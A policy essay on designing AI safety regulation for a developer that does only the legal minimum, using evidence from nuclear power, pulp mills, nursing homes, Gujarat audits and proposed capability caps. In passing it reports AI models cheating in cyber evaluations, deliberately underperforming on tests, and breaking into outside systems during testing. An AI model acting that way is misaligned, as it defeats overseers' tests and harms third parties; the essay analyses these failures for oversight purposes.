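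Dangerous-capability tests give more reliable evidence when a model succeeds than when it fails. A model that completes a difficult cyberattack has shown that it can, but one that fails may have been given too little computing power. AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changed the results, so a reluctant developer could get a reassuring result just by spending little on the test. AISI also found cheating by models in all its cyber capability evaluations. Tests also become less useful as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology benchmark tasks were no longer useful for measuring what newer models could do, and that recent gains were mostly on the hardest tasks.

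Incident reports depend on the company noticing the incident. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the two it managed to reach hadn't detected the activity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's search of about 141,000 test records had missed a fourth incident, from January. The company found it in August while preparing files for the outside organisation METR, then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

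A company that keeps no records and never looks for incidents can truthfully report none. A regulator that judged companies by the number of incidents they reported would penalise those that looked hardest. It would do better to check whether each company keeps complete records and searches them, and to search a random sample of the records itself.

### Results and effort

A law can require results for misuse safeguards and for the security of model weights against ordinary criminals and insiders. For instance, it could set a maximum success rate for hired attackers. The developer's motives would then matter little, as long as the regulator kept its attackers' methods up to date and could block a release.

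A law can also set limits on known alignment failures, but a regulator should treat a pass as a minimum, not as proof that a model is aligned. The regulator would need to use several kinds of test for each failure, keep some of them secret, and limit how often a company could resubmit a model. A developer that met the limits without caring about them would probably still have a safer model than it would have built without the law, at least for the failures the law covers. The exception is a developer that trains its model so narrowly for the tests that the training hides a fault someone would otherwise have noticed.

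The law can require companies to produce findings others can check about dangerous capabilities and incidents, but it can't require a particular finding. A rule that rewarded low capability scores or few incidents would give companies a reason to run weak tests and keep poor records. It makes more sense to require complete records of what models did and a minimum amount of computing power for each test.

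The law can impose only a duty of effort in the search for unknown failures. It can require experienced testers, several weeks with each model, and written answers to the testers' objections. A reluctant developer could meet these requirements with mediocre testers and dismissive answers. If it had to move staff from unmeasured work to meet them, then under the multitask model its AI might even end up less safe. But a good tester with four weeks and a right to an answer is more likely to find a failure than one with three days and no such right.

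A regulator could measure part of this effort by giving the developer's testers a model with a hidden flaw and seeing whether they find it. AISI has used this kind of exercise to compare ten methods for detecting models that deliberately underperform. The exercise would expose an incompetent team, but it tests only for faults that somebody has already thought of. A company could also keep an excellent team for the exercise and then give it no time with the model it was about to release.

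## Can a rule make a reluctant firm care about safety?

A rule can make a reluctant firm behave much better, but there is little evidence that a rule alone makes the firm care. The closest example is American nuclear power companies, which became much more serious about safety after 1979 under pressure from their regulator, their insurers and one another. If a firm came to care more, the difference would show mostly in work that nobody inspects. People in dangerous industries call the shared habits and attitudes behind such work a safety culture.

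### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained from the reactor. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made a similar mistake in 1977 without serious harm. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors had then strongly urged it to send operators clear instructions, but it still hadn't done so when the Three Mile Island accident happened thirteen months later.

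President Carter appointed the mathematician John Kemeny to lead the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. Kemeny's commission criticised both the nuclear industry and its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), for equating safety with meeting regulations. The rules had become so complicated that complying with them took immense effort. The commission still wanted strict government standards, but warned that "merely meeting the requirements of a government regulation does not guarantee safety". It told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence as well.

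The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. About every two years, it sent a team of around 20 people, many on loan from other utilities, to each plant for two weeks. They watched crews at work and in simulators, avoided checklists, and graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

Once a year, INPO's president showed all the grades to the utilities' chief executives in a closed meeting. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, quote one executive's account from Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The top-rated utilities got praise and a plaque, while the lowest-rated sat through a frank discussion of their problems. The executive called this "management by embarrassment". The industry's mutual insurer also charged highly rated plants lower premiums.

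INPO at first sent its reports to the whole industry, but Rees found that inspectors softened their criticism because chief executives were nervous about bluntness. INPO then began giving each report only to the plant's owner, and INPO's chief executive, James Ellis, said that discussions became more candid. This raises a doubt about AI laws that rely on publication. But the industry also had an interest in secrecy. INPO once wrote to the NRC to object to the agency's use of performance figures to compare plants and put pressure on their owners.

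Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to the involvement of top executives and private criticism by peers, not to federal authority or penalties. Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant is a reason to doubt that, because peer pressure worked on the company, the most reluctant firm, only after the government had closed the plant. From 1984, INPO's inspectors kept finding serious problems there, including staff asleep on the job, and the company's managers kept resisting. The NRC eventually shut the plant down. An industry panel then condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

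#### Did the plants become safer?

American nuclear plants produced less than half their maximum output in the early 1970s and almost 91 per cent in 2010. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell by almost 90 per cent between 1980 and 1995, according to industry figures in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996). Taylor and Wolak cite research showing that the risk of an unplanned outage fell most at the plants where it had been highest before the accident. We would expect this if the pressure worked on laggards, although the worst plants also had the most room to improve.

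INPO deserves only part of the credit. The NRC changed its oversight after the accident, and Taylor and Wolak also point to mergers that put more plants under experienced operators, and to pricing schemes and electricity markets that rewarded owners for keeping plants running. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* attributes any safety culture the industry had to the protesters who learned enough engineering to challenge new plants.

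These figures also measure reliability better than they measure the risk of a catastrophe. In 2002, when INPO had been visiting American plants for two decades, workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The owner had persuaded the NRC to let it postpone an inspection.

### Hostages of one another

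INPO worked as well as it did partly because the utilities believed that one company's accident would hurt them all. "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee," said Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison. The country had other ways to make electricity, so a second accident might have closed every nuclear plant. Most utilities were also local monopolies, so they could help each other without losing customers, and price regulation limited what they could gain by taking risks. Taylor and Wolak worry that electricity markets have weakened that limit. During shortages in Texas in 2011, prices reached $3,000 for a unit of power that cost a nuclear plant about $15 to produce. Prices that high would give an owner a strong reason to put off a safety shutdown.

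AI developers face something like a Texas shortage all the time, because they compete for the same customers and the one with the best model can earn enormous sums. It is also unclear whether an accident at one company would hurt the others. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, California sued only OpenAI, and a competitor might reasonably have expected to gain customers from the scandal. A deadlier accident could lead governments to restrict every developer, but that prospect would change companies' behaviour only if they believed in it beforehand. Some of their leaders seem to want shared limits. Still, frontier developers don't appear to have anything like INPO, where rival companies' engineers inspect each other's work and chief executives see the grades.

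### Pulp mills that went beyond the law

Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton studied 14 pulp mills in Australia, New Zealand, British Columbia and the American states of Washington and Georgia to find out why some firms do more than the law requires (*Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance*, 2003). They interviewed managers, and often regulators and local activists, then classified each mill's management by its attitudes and actions. They made these classifications before analysing the pollution data, so that a clean record wouldn't make managers look more committed.

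| Management style | Organic pollution in water (kg a day) | Suspended solids (kg a day) | Chemical spills per mill per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| True Believer | 1,288 | 4,510 | 0 |
| Environmental Strategist | 2,304 | 3,439 | 1.5 |
| Committed Complier | 3,607 | 6,155 | 3.5 |
| Reluctant Complier | 4,726 | 7,212 | 3 |

Management style predicted pollution much better than a mill's country or state did. American regulators had a reputation for tougher enforcement, but American mills were no cleaner on average. The sample is very small, however, with only one full Reluctant Complier and spill figures for just seven mills. Money may also explain part of the pattern. Companies with better profits in the early 1990s tended to have greener managers later, although two mills that struggled financially throughout the decade were True Believers.

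The Reluctant Complier released 3.7 times as much organic pollution as the average True Believer. But its pollution had fallen greatly since the 1960s, as it had across the industry. Kagan and colleagues attribute the largest cuts to expensive equipment that mills installed because regulators required it or soon would. The law had made this mill much cleaner, yet its managers were still reluctant in the late 1990s.

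Pressure from neighbours helps explain why other mills went further. One of the cleanest stood on the waterfront of a sizeable city, in view of downtown offices and a busy road. Its managers invited activists to their negotiations with regulators and phoned them after a spill. The Reluctant Complier was the main employer in a small company town, where few people pressed it to do more. But pressure didn't always work. The city mill became open to activists only after its management changed, and a New Zealand mill responded to a Greenpeace campaign by going to court and running its own publicity campaign. The researchers couldn't explain why some managers cared more than others.

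Unlike the smell of a pulp mill, an AI model's ability to help someone build a weapon isn't apparent to the public, so public pressure will mostly follow incidents. A company's own staff are best placed to notice a hidden danger early.

### Nursing homes and the inspector's manner

In *Regulating Aged Care* (2007), John Braithwaite, Toni Makkai and Valerie Braithwaite report on nearly two decades of research into nursing home regulation in the United States, Australia and England. American inspectors enforced hundreds of detailed rules, and the researchers found much ritualism in American homes, with staff perfecting the paperwork at the expense of the residents. When a scheme in Illinois gave homes credit for pictures on the walls, as a sign of a homelike setting, some put up pages torn from magazines. Australia had only 31 broad standards at the time. Its inspectors talked to residents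 and staff about whether a home met them, and independent raters usually reached the same conclusions as the inspectors.

In Australia, the researchers interviewed the managers of about 400 homes after an inspection and followed many of the homes to the next one, up to two years later. Compliance improved more when managers felt that the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. It also improved after visits from inspectors who openly disapproved of failures but treated staff with respect. Homes did worse than this when inspectors tolerated failures, and compliance declined when inspectors humiliated staff. Managers' estimates of how likely and how severe a penalty would be were only weakly related to whether their homes complied.

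This is some of the best evidence that a regulator can improve a firm's motives, but the researchers didn't assign inspectors' attitudes at random. Inspectors may have shown more trust in managers who already meant to improve. Most of those managers were also nurses, who presumably already cared about patients. An owner who cared only about profit might have taken advantage of the same trust. Braithwaite and his colleagues wanted inspectors to have escalating penalties in reserve for such cases.

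An AI company's closest equivalent to these nurses is probably its safety researchers, not its chief executive. An inspector who treated them as colleagues might hear about worries that never reach an official report. Nobody has tested this, because regulators have only just started to inspect frontier developers.

### Can worried employees change a company's decisions?

Many employees of frontier AI companies are worried. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profits over safety. We can't tell from anonymous sources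 how common these views are, but 1,171 employees of frontier companies also signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

AI companies depend on a small number of people who could easily find work elsewhere, which gives their staff unusual power. In 2018, after thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, a promise it dropped in 2025. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. But they were trying to restore a chief executive rather than slow down a release, and many of them owned shares whose value depended on the company's success.

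Worried employees can also leave. If they keep leaving, fewer people remain to object, and the company may become less careful. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Both companies say they are prepared to slow down. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security. Neither said staff objections were the reason, and outsiders can't tell how much those objections mattered. The clearest public case is still the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released despite its testers' doubts.

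#### What the law adds

Safety staff at an AI company have a stronger position if the law requires what they are asking for. The engineer who warned his company before Three Mile Island could not cite a legal duty, so his colleagues could ignore him without breaking a rule. Under California's SB 53, though, safety staff can mostly insist only on what the company's own framework promises, so a reluctant developer decides how much the law helps them. For example, if the framework doesn't promise a response to testers' objections, staff can't demand one.

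Whistleblower protection lets employees take a concern outside the company at less risk to their careers, and managers who know this may deal with the concern sooner. But whistleblowing often damages employees' careers even where the law forbids retaliation. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies for *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) and found that employees brought 17 per cent of them to light. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their jobs change significantly. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed a much larger proportion of frauds than in other industries.

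SB 53 offers no such reward, and an employee of an AI company may own shares that would lose value if a report delayed a release. Many of the most useful warnings may also not qualify for protection, because the law covers a specific and substantial danger or a violation, not a vague sense that something is wrong. Companies may have received reports under the law and acted on them, but there is no public evidence either way.

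### When safety becomes the compliance department's job

A law can also weaken a company's safety staff if its leaders start to treat safety as a matter for lawyers and auditors. Federal law required American nuclear plants to have internal auditors. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, examined data from November 1996 to January 1998 on more than 200 problems reported at the plants it monitored. The internal auditors hadn't found any of the problems, which were found by plant workers or government inspectors or became obvious when equipment broke.

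Something similar could happen at an AI company. Before the law, a researcher with doubts about a model might have argued with the manager in charge of releasing it. Afterwards, the manager might ask the compliance team whether the company had met its obligations, and consider the matter settled if it had. OpenAI has already put its legal department in charge of changes to the framework it wrote for regulators. That is a sensible way to handle a legal document, though, and doesn't show that lawyers decide what is safe.

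A compliance department can also protect safety work by handling researchers' paperwork. The greenest pulp mills tended to involve the people who ran production in environmental decisions instead of leaving those decisions to specialists, so the risk probably depends on whether compliance staff support the people who understand the model or replace them. No published study has followed an AI developer's safety staff before and after SB 53. An outsider could learn a lot by comparing who could stop a release in each period and how often they did, but companies rarely disclose either.

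## Which rules would work on a developer that does only what is required?

Marlow, the invented developer that obeys every AI safety law to the letter and spends nothing beyond that, would probably do its best safety work under a rule that had someone else choose its examiner and barred each new model from the market until the examiner was satisfied. No law on catastrophic AI risk yet does both. Most current proposals require less, and Marlow's lawyers could find a cheap way to comply with nearly all of them.

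### Audits, and who pays for them

The best evidence on independent audits comes from factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since the 1990s Gujarat had required many plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year trial with 473 plants, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly selected about half the plants, and for those they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had engineers repeat some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

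Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the particulate limit, when 59 per cent actually did. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors working under the new terms were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and became more truthful only at the plants with the new terms, so the difference came from the terms rather than from better auditors.

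Pollution at the plants with reformed audits fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from a regulator that could shut them down. These firms were reluctant, but they polluted less because that regulator received honest reports about them. The trial changed several things at once, though, so we can't tell which mattered most.

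Illinois will use something closer to the old Gujarat system. From 2028, Marlow will choose and pay its own auditor. It can't make the fee depend on the result, but it can hire a more agreeable firm the following year, and every auditor will know that. California has started to build parts of a better system. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the governor signed two laws on AI auditing in September. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, one sets up working groups to write standards for auditors, and the other creates a state registry of auditors and bars anyone not on it from auditing AI. A state with such a registry could pick each developer's auditor from it at random, as Gujarat did.

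Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to the big accounting firms, which stake their reputations on each company they approve. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's books. But the threat of ruin didn't stop Andersen from approving those books for years. In 2000, Enron was paying it roughly $1 million a week for auditing and consulting combined.

The federal government has left safety to the companies. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the accord AI executives signed at the White House in September includes independent audits, but signing is voluntary. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves".

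Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. It wants auditors to see far more of a company's private information than they do now. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, an auditor spends a limited time on particular systems. At the highest, the auditor checks the company continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive it. They recommend starting at the lower levels, partly because the highest would need techniques that don't exist yet. That order suits a committed developer, which has little to hide, but a low-level audit of Marlow would mostly confirm whatever Marlow had decided to show.

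Gallagher's more basic objection is that auditing achieves little if the standard demands little. Suppose Gujarat had let each plant set its own pollution limit. An honest auditor would then have reported full compliance at the dirtiest plants in the state. An audit finding that Marlow had kept its own vague promises might even help it in court. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

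### Penalties that escalate

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that a regulator begin with persuasion and turn to harsher measures only if a firm fails to cooperate. They drew this as a pyramid. Most cases end at the base, with advice or a warning letter. Fewer reach civil fines or prosecution, and at the tip the regulator suspends or revokes the firm's licence. Starting with persuasion spares committed firms from threats they don't deserve, and a regulator with a frightening last step should rarely have to take it. The EU has something like a full pyramid for AI, from requests for documents up to withdrawal from the market, while California has little more than one level of fine.

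Marlow would ignore the lower steps of the pyramid, where the penalties are smaller than the cost of complying. Suppose a required evaluation costs $5 million a year, and the penalties for skipping it are a warning the first time, then $1 million, then $50 million, then a ban on new releases. Even if the state caught it every time, Marlow would skip the evaluation for two years, save $10 million, pay $1 million and start testing in the third year. By then it would have released several generations of untested models. A regulator could prevent this by making Marlow complete the skipped evaluations at every step, so that it saves nothing by waiting, and by starting higher up the pyramid for serious breaches.

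A firm that only looks cooperative is harder to deal with. Marlow answers every letter promptly and sends whatever is asked for, so officials may never see a reason to move up a step. As a safeguard, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public-interest groups the same information and right to take a firm to court as the regulator has. In AI, this might let the Midas Project sue a company for ignoring its own framework, which none of the three American state laws allows.

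### Approval before release

If a developer needs permission to sell, delay can put far more pressure on it than a fine. Suppose a new model would bring Marlow an extra $4 billion a year. Each day without approval would cost it about $11 million, and in a little over two hours it would lose as much as California's maximum fine for one violation. So Marlow's managers would want the safety evidence ready as much as its safety staff did.

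Reluctant developers, however, would study what the agency had accepted from other companies and submit the least evidence that would pass. The agency therefore has to know what evidence to demand, and it needs enough skilled people to evaluate it under pressure. Even the FDA has struggled with evaluating evidence under pressure. Since 1992 it has charged drug companies fees and promised to review most applications by a deadline. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved just before the deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed the analysis.

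Requiring approval before release also gives Marlow a reason to keep its strongest models in-house, where it can use them to speed up its research without anyone's permission. Such a law would therefore need to require a second approval before a company runs a dangerous model internally at scale.

### Liability with compulsory insurance

Liability gives Marlow too little reason to prevent a catastrophe that would cause more damage than Marlow could pay for. Suppose Marlow is worth $100 billion and runs a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, while Marlow's expected payment is only $100 million. A safeguard that cost $200 million a year and halved the risk would cut the expected damage by $500 million but Marlow's expected payment by only $50 million, so Marlow wouldn't buy it.

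Compulsory insurance narrows this gap, because an insurer has its own money at risk and can inspect Marlow and charge less for good practice. For $500 billion of cover, the premium would have to include about $500 million a year for expected claims. Halving the risk would save Marlow about $250 million a year, enough to pay for the safeguard. But no insurer could sell a policy that size. American nuclear plants have only about $16 billion of cover between them under the Price-Anderson Act, which also caps what their owners can owe. If an accident exhausts one plant's own policy, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute, so owners have a financial as well as a reputational reason to watch one another.

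Gabriel Weil suggests collecting some of the money earlier. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should award punitive damages for small accidents that could have been enormous. If an incident caused $10 million of damage and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion, the court would add about $1 billion in punitive damages. However, the court would have to estimate that chance, and two respectable experts could easily differ by a factor of a hundred.

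Liability can also discourage a company from looking for faults. If a tester's memo might become evidence that Marlow knew about a danger, its lawyers would prefer that the tester report by phone. Liability would have to be accompanied by rules that require written records, or it could damage the unmeasured safety work it is supposed to encourage.

### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose a market for regulation. The government would choose the outcomes, such as a maximum rate for some kind of accident, and license private companies to work out how to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these companies as its regulator and obey it. The regulators would compete for clients, which would give them a reason to invent cheaper and better methods than a government office might.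 The government would check the results and revoke the licence of any regulator whose clients failed to achieve the outcomes.

Marlow would hire the most lenient licensed regulator, much as Gujarat's plants chose their auditors. The Gujarat remedy is awkward here because regulators assigned at random by the government would no longer compete for clients, and that competition is supposed to produce better methods.

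The government could instead change how it pays private regulators. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled two payment schemes. They argue that paying regulators only for the violations they catch would work badly, because developers would adjust their conduct to how hard the regulators looked, leaving the regulators little reason to improve. They prefer to pay a regulator every time unless the government finds that it missed unsafe conduct it should have caught. The government would then have to find what a specialist missed, and it has no agreed outcome to measure for the risk of losing control of an advanced model.

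### Rules aimed at the company

Any of these designs must define who has to obey it, and a developer that does only what is required will look there first for a way out. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large AI companies instead of models above some amount of training computation. They point out that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Lawyers could also dispute whether the count includes the computation used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a training run that crashed. A company that wanted to avoid the rule might choose whichever counting method kept its model just under the threshold.

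Events have supported them. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. If Anthropic counted operations the way California's SB 53 does, that law would not have required a transparency report for most of that year's models. Anthropic seems to have fallen below the threshold because its methods became more efficient, but Marlow could stay below it on purpose.

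Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on something like a company's yearly spending on AI research or computing power. Marlow couldn't escape such a rule without shrinking the research that makes it competitive. The law could also cover conduct not tied to any single model, such as how a company protects its algorithmic secrets or watches for sabotage by its own staff. A spending trigger's main weakness is that it misses a small company with a cheap but dangerous model. It also determines only which companies must comply, and Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what those companies would have to do. If the law attached SB 53's present duties to the new trigger, Marlow would write the same vague framework and apply it to more models.

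### Rewards for verified safety

In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) argues that governments should pay for safety while there is little political support for requiring it. He suggests tax credits for safety research, tax breaks for customers who buy certified systems, preference in government contracts, and a presidential medal. He models the research credit on the 1983 American law that subsidised work on drugs for rare diseases. Drug companies already had plenty of money, but the subsidy changed what they spent additional money on. He thinks AI companies need a similar incentive, and notes that OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a safety team that reportedly got 1 or 2 per cent.

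Marlow would start by relabelling existing work as safety research. If it already spends $100 million a year on making its models more reliable, and an official accepts the label, a 20 per cent credit pays it $20 million for changing nothing. Arbel accepts that safety work is hard to tell from capability work, but thinks elaborate schemes to divert modest subsidies would be irrational, since companies already invest heavily in capabilities. That addresses the worry about diverting money, but relabelling takes no elaborate scheme. Arbel also cites a voluntary American programme whose member workplaces have injury rates about half the average for their industries, though workplaces that were already safe were probably the most likely to join.

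Prestige is harder to fake, and might sway staff who could work anywhere. It would have the least effect on a company whose leaders don't care what safety researchers think of them.

| Design | What Marlow would do | What would escape | Who might find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Promise little and hire a lenient auditor | Low standards | The auditor, if someone rechecks its work |
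| Escalating penalties | Break a rule until the next penalty hurts | Polite, well-documented neglect | Officials, and outside groups if they can see the files |
| Approval before release | Submit the least evidence that has passed before | Models used only inside the company | Reviewers, before any customer gets the model |
| Liability with insurance | Avoid likely lawsuits and written doubts | Damage too large for anyone to pay | Insurers, or victims afterwards |
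| Licensed private regulators | Hire the most lenient one | Anything the government can't measure | The government, if it checks the regulators' results |
| Company-level rules | Apply the same thin framework to every model | Small companies with dangerous models | Whoever enforces the duties attached to the rule |
| Rewards | Relabel existing work | Work that no certificate covers | Tax inspectors and certifiers |

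### Who should write the minimum standard?

Except for liability, all these designs need someone to write a standard. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal for company-level rules and now works at OpenAI, has argued that the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to write the best standards into law, and that technologists should lead. On this view, SB 53's decision not to prescribe methods is arguably a strength. The 10²⁶ threshold, the law's main technical number, is good evidence for his view, because it was already a poor guide to which models were at the frontier less than a year after the law took effect.

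Gallagher replies for the Midas Project that lawmakers probably shouldn't write technical standards, but that if companies write their own rules, the system "will converge on the weakest rules", because a company with a stricter rule takes on a burden that its rivals avoid. The 2026 revisions only partly fit this prediction, since Meta and Google DeepMind strengthened more commitments than they weakened. But the average developer's conduct matters little in Marlow's case, because Marlow would immediately copy the weakest framework.

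Gallagher prefers a model from accounting, where an independent board of experts writes the rules for American companies and a federal regulator oversees the board. Under this model, neither Marlow nor a legislature would write the rules. But the accounting board can still yield to political pressure. In the early 1990s it planned to make companies count employees' stock options as an expense. Companies lobbied Congress, the Senate voted overwhelmingly against the plan, and the board backed down for about a decade.

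*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report from November, takes a position between the two. It argues that acting too soon may lock in bad policy, while waiting leaves the public exposed. It proposes making companies disclose how they manage risk, giving government bodies the means to verify those disclosures, and using the resulting evidence to write later laws. The report calls SB 53 a critical first step that should not be the last, and recommends stronger outside evaluation and fuller information about serious incidents.

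Regulation that starts with disclosure works best on companies that have findings to report. Marlow's reports would be short and accurate, and officials would learn about AI risk mostly from competitors that had looked for it. Officials could still compare the reports and ask Marlow why it skipped a test that everyone else ran. A law could go further and require every developer to adopt any safeguard that most of its competitors already use. The minimum standard would then rise without legislators having to set each new level, though companies might not disclose good practices that they wanted to remain free to drop.

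### Committed firms, scarce experts and foreign rivals

Strict rules also burden developers that don't need them. A day's delay hurts a committed company about as much as it hurts Marlow, and an audit takes up the time of the few people who understand the model best. A lighter process for companies with good records would reduce this burden, but Marlow would be very good at building such a record, so it would probably qualify too.

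Random selection is a better way to save effort. Suppose a thorough examination costs $10 million and the state examines one release in four, for an average of $2.5 million per release. If Marlow could save $5 million by neglecting a release, and an examination would certainly expose the neglect, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million to deter Marlow. That is far above any penalty in the American state laws, but much smaller than the EU's maximum.

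Skilled examiners may be scarcer than money. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a dearth of technical expertise in government, and companies compete for the same people. Among the contributors to the Carnegie report, one has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. More inspections wouldn't make up for a lack of judgement. In a second Gujarat study, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues found that roughly doubling inspections at randomly chosen plants did little to reduce pollution. The regulator was already using its own knowledge to target the worst polluters, and the extra visits mostly found violations too small for it to punish. An AI regulator would probably need some random checks to deter Marlow and some experienced people who know where to look.

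Foreign competition weakens some rules much more than others. A rule about what a company may sell applies to foreign sellers too. Arbel notes that Korean, Japanese and Chinese manufacturers redesigned their products to qualify for American energy-efficiency incentives. Sales rules do little, however, about models whose weights anyone can download. A rule about training or internal use applies only to companies within the country's jurisdiction. American officials who see AI as a race with China are therefore most likely to resist the rules that would close the gap for internal use.

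### A shared limit on capability

Altman and Brockman proposed a different kind of rule in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. Developers would agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin reports that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement, so Marlow could sign it without changing what it does.

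They suggest perplexity as the measure, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the geometric mean is 1/4, so its perplexity is 4. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge body of text, while other techniques mainly make use of it. One advantage of perplexity as a rule for a reluctant company is that it would be a single number that Marlow didn't write, somewhat like a limit in grams per mile.

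Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. First, it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index, and Faisal reports the comparison as follows.

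| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Such a limit might still slow progress. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that among models with downloadable weights, those with the same perplexity have improved about half as fast as the best models overall. If that held for the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, such a limit could at most halve the pace of progress. Companies that couldn't improve prediction would probably put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

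Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the limit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, he thinks a developer could change how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong, at almost no cost. Companies usually try to inflate their scores, but under a cap Marlow would want its model to look less capable than it was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that different companies' scores are hard to compare because they divide text into units differently and train on different data. An assigned auditor could remove much of the comparison problem by measuring every model on the same secret text, with a common unit. The auditor would have more trouble with a model that its developer had deliberately trained to predict badly.

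The third objection is the most serious when a company does only what is required. If a cap covers only the first stage of training, Marlow will put its money into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk that a model will act against its developers' intentions. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice environments contributed to some recent incidents. A company that obeyed the cap exactly could therefore build a more dangerous model than it would have built without the cap.

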